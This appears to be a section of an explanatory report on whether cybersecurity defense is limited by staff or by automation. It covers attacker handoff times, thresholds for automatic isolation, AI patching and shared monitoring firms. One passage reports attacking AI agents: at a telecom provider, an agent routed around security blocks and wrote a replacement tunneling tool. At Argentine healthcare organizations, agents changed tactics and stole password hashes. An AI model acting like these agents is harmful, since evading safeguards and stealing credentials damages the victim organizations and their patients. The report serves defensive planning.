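Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a first break-in and the intruder handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The 22-second figure doesn't measure how long defenders have to respond. One reason for the drop is that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

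The median time intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). Mandiant attributes the rise to spies and malicious insiders who try to stay hidden for long periods. Defenders still have days to find many intruders, and finding a quiet one takes patient work by experienced people. Speed is a strong argument against relying on people for the first response to a fast attack, but not against relying on them for the rest of the defense.

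### Letting software act first

Software can disconnect a machine within seconds, so the first response doesn't have to wait for staff. But it will sometimes disconnect the wrong machine. Suppose a tool disconnects a machine whenever it judges an alert malicious, and misjudges 1.2% of harmless alerts, the error rate of Tsegai and colleagues' best design. With 1,200 alerts a day, it would wrongly disconnect about 14 machines. Checking them would take an analyst a little over two hours, which most teams could manage. In an office, the disconnections would cause 14 people to lose some working time, but in a hospital, one of the machines might be showing a nurse what medication a patient needs.

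The threshold for acting should therefore depend on the machine. By the rule Chowdhury and Tanvir use, if a wrong disconnection costs $100 and an attack that spreads costs $50,000, the tool should disconnect the machine when the probability of an attack is above 0.2%. If a wrong disconnection also costs $50,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Attackers could exploit a low threshold by making harmless machines look infected, so that the organization shuts down its own network.

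Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, suggests giving an AI agent a "narrow scope, real authority, and named owner" in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). A SOC could, for example, let a tool disconnect office laptops on its own but require a named manager's approval for servers that patients or customers depend on. Someone would still have to be reachable at night to give those approvals, so this would only reduce the need for staff.

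An attack may also continue after an automatic block. When security software stopped the agent at the telecom provider from using one flaw, the agent tried something else. When the software blocked its tunneling tool, the agent wrote a replacement. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization, Columbus reports, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after its first attempt failed and had stolen five password hashes 17 minutes later. A block is a strong sign of an attack, so it should trigger an investigation. Staff capacity would matter much less if defensive agents could also investigate reliably, but the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests were not yet reliable enough.

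AI can also write patches. Cisco describes a two-year competition by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which seven finalist teams built systems to find and fix flaws in real open-source code. All seven systems are now publicly available. Google uses an agent called CodeMender for the same purpose. These descriptions come from the organizations themselves. An AI system could have offered PHP's developers more ways to fix their 2024 flaw, but someone would still have had to choose among them and decide which users' software the fix would break.

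Automatic patching shifts that risk to users. WordPress's forced updates protected most sites without using AI, but automatic updates can do great harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A supplier that installs updates in stages can catch such errors early, but leaves some customers exposed for longer.

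Even instant patching would not stop many attacks, because they begin before a patch exists. Positive Technologies reports that, in Mandiant's data, attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available, though a few flaws used secretly for months could account for much of that average. Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, reports that the security company Miggo and Amazon's cloud business recommend temporary protection first, such as blocking requests to the vulnerable feature. Both companies sell products to organizations facing this problem. A team can add temporary protection quickly and then install the patch during normal hours, but it must keep track of each temporary measure and remove it later.

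### Sharing analysts between organizations

Small organizations can get more from scarce staff by sharing them. Crowley reports that employers often pay outside firms to monitor their systems after hours, or to do the first triage and pass on what looks serious.

Suppose ten towns each want one analyst on duty around the clock, which takes five employees per town. They need 50 employees in total, and each analyst on duty is busy only a fifth of the time. A monitoring firm could cover all ten towns with three analysts on duty, which takes 15 employees. Each analyst on duty would be busy two-thirds of the time, and alerts would wait less than five minutes on average.

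Sharing a team also means that an overload affects every town at once. If an emergency like the PHP flaws doubled the alerts in every town on the same day, ten separate analysts would each have a utilization of 0.40. The shared team would have a utilization of 1.33, which is more work than it could handle, and all ten towns would have to wait. The firm could keep spare staff for such days, but customers would have to pay for people who are usually idle.

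Outside analysts also lack local knowledge. They may not know that a town's finance office always transfers large files on the last day of the month, so when a transfer triggers an alert, they pass it to someone in the town who does. If that person is asleep, or the contract doesn't let the firm disconnect anything, the response is delayed. Tim Burke, who runs a technology consulting firm, told Muncaster that organizations should decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. Doing so may help a town more than adding an analyst at its monitoring firm.

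An attacker who breaks into a shared provider may also reach its customers. The agent that attacked the telecom provider listed about 80 backups from a monitoring system that covered the provider's managed-services customers. A town that can't staff its own defense may still be safer with a provider, but its security then depends partly on how rested the provider's staff are and how well the provider looks after its own systems.

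### Four kinds of organization

Large companies can usually pay for more analysts, so their limit is more likely to be visibility, old systems or slow approvals. In a Cisco survey of 8,000 security leaders, 36% chose AI-powered defense among their top three investments for the next two years and 25% chose people. Cisco sells security products, and the survey measured what leaders plan to fund, not what would help most. A large company could identify its own limit by measuring how long each step takes in its next few incidents. If most of the time passes before anyone opens the alert, the company needs more triage capacity or fewer alerts. If most of it passes while people look for a server's owner, hiring more analysts would do little to shorten the delay.

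A hospital or local government may have nobody on duty at night, and one hire won't change that. Attackers do target such places. Columbus reports that one attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organizations with the help of AI agents, and according to Coker, government agencies and services received 27% of the attacks Microsoft counted in 2026. An organization with one part-time administrator would probably gain more from automatic updates, fewer permissions and outside monitoring than from hiring a second one. Staff capacity still matters, because someone has to set up these measures and answer when the monitoring firm calls.

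In a surge like October 2026, a response firm comes closest to being limited only by staff. It already has tools and customers willing to pay, but it can't train an experienced investigator in a few weeks. If every investigator is busy, the next victim has to wait. AI could shorten each case by searching logs or drafting reports, so the firm's capacity depends on the expert hours each case needs as well as the number of experts. Burnout is especially harmful here because the firm can't replace anyone who leaves until the surge is over.

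Volunteer software projects have a different shortage, because only a few maintainers know the code well enough to judge which reports and proposed patches to accept, while AI tools let people send more of both with almost no effort. Volunteers on curl have about three hours a week each, so paying one maintainer for a single full day would add more time than two volunteers have in a week. Money would help less where maintainers disagree about what a fix may break, as PHP's maintainers did. Pay could also change why people do the work, since some volunteers may not want to turn a hobby into a job.
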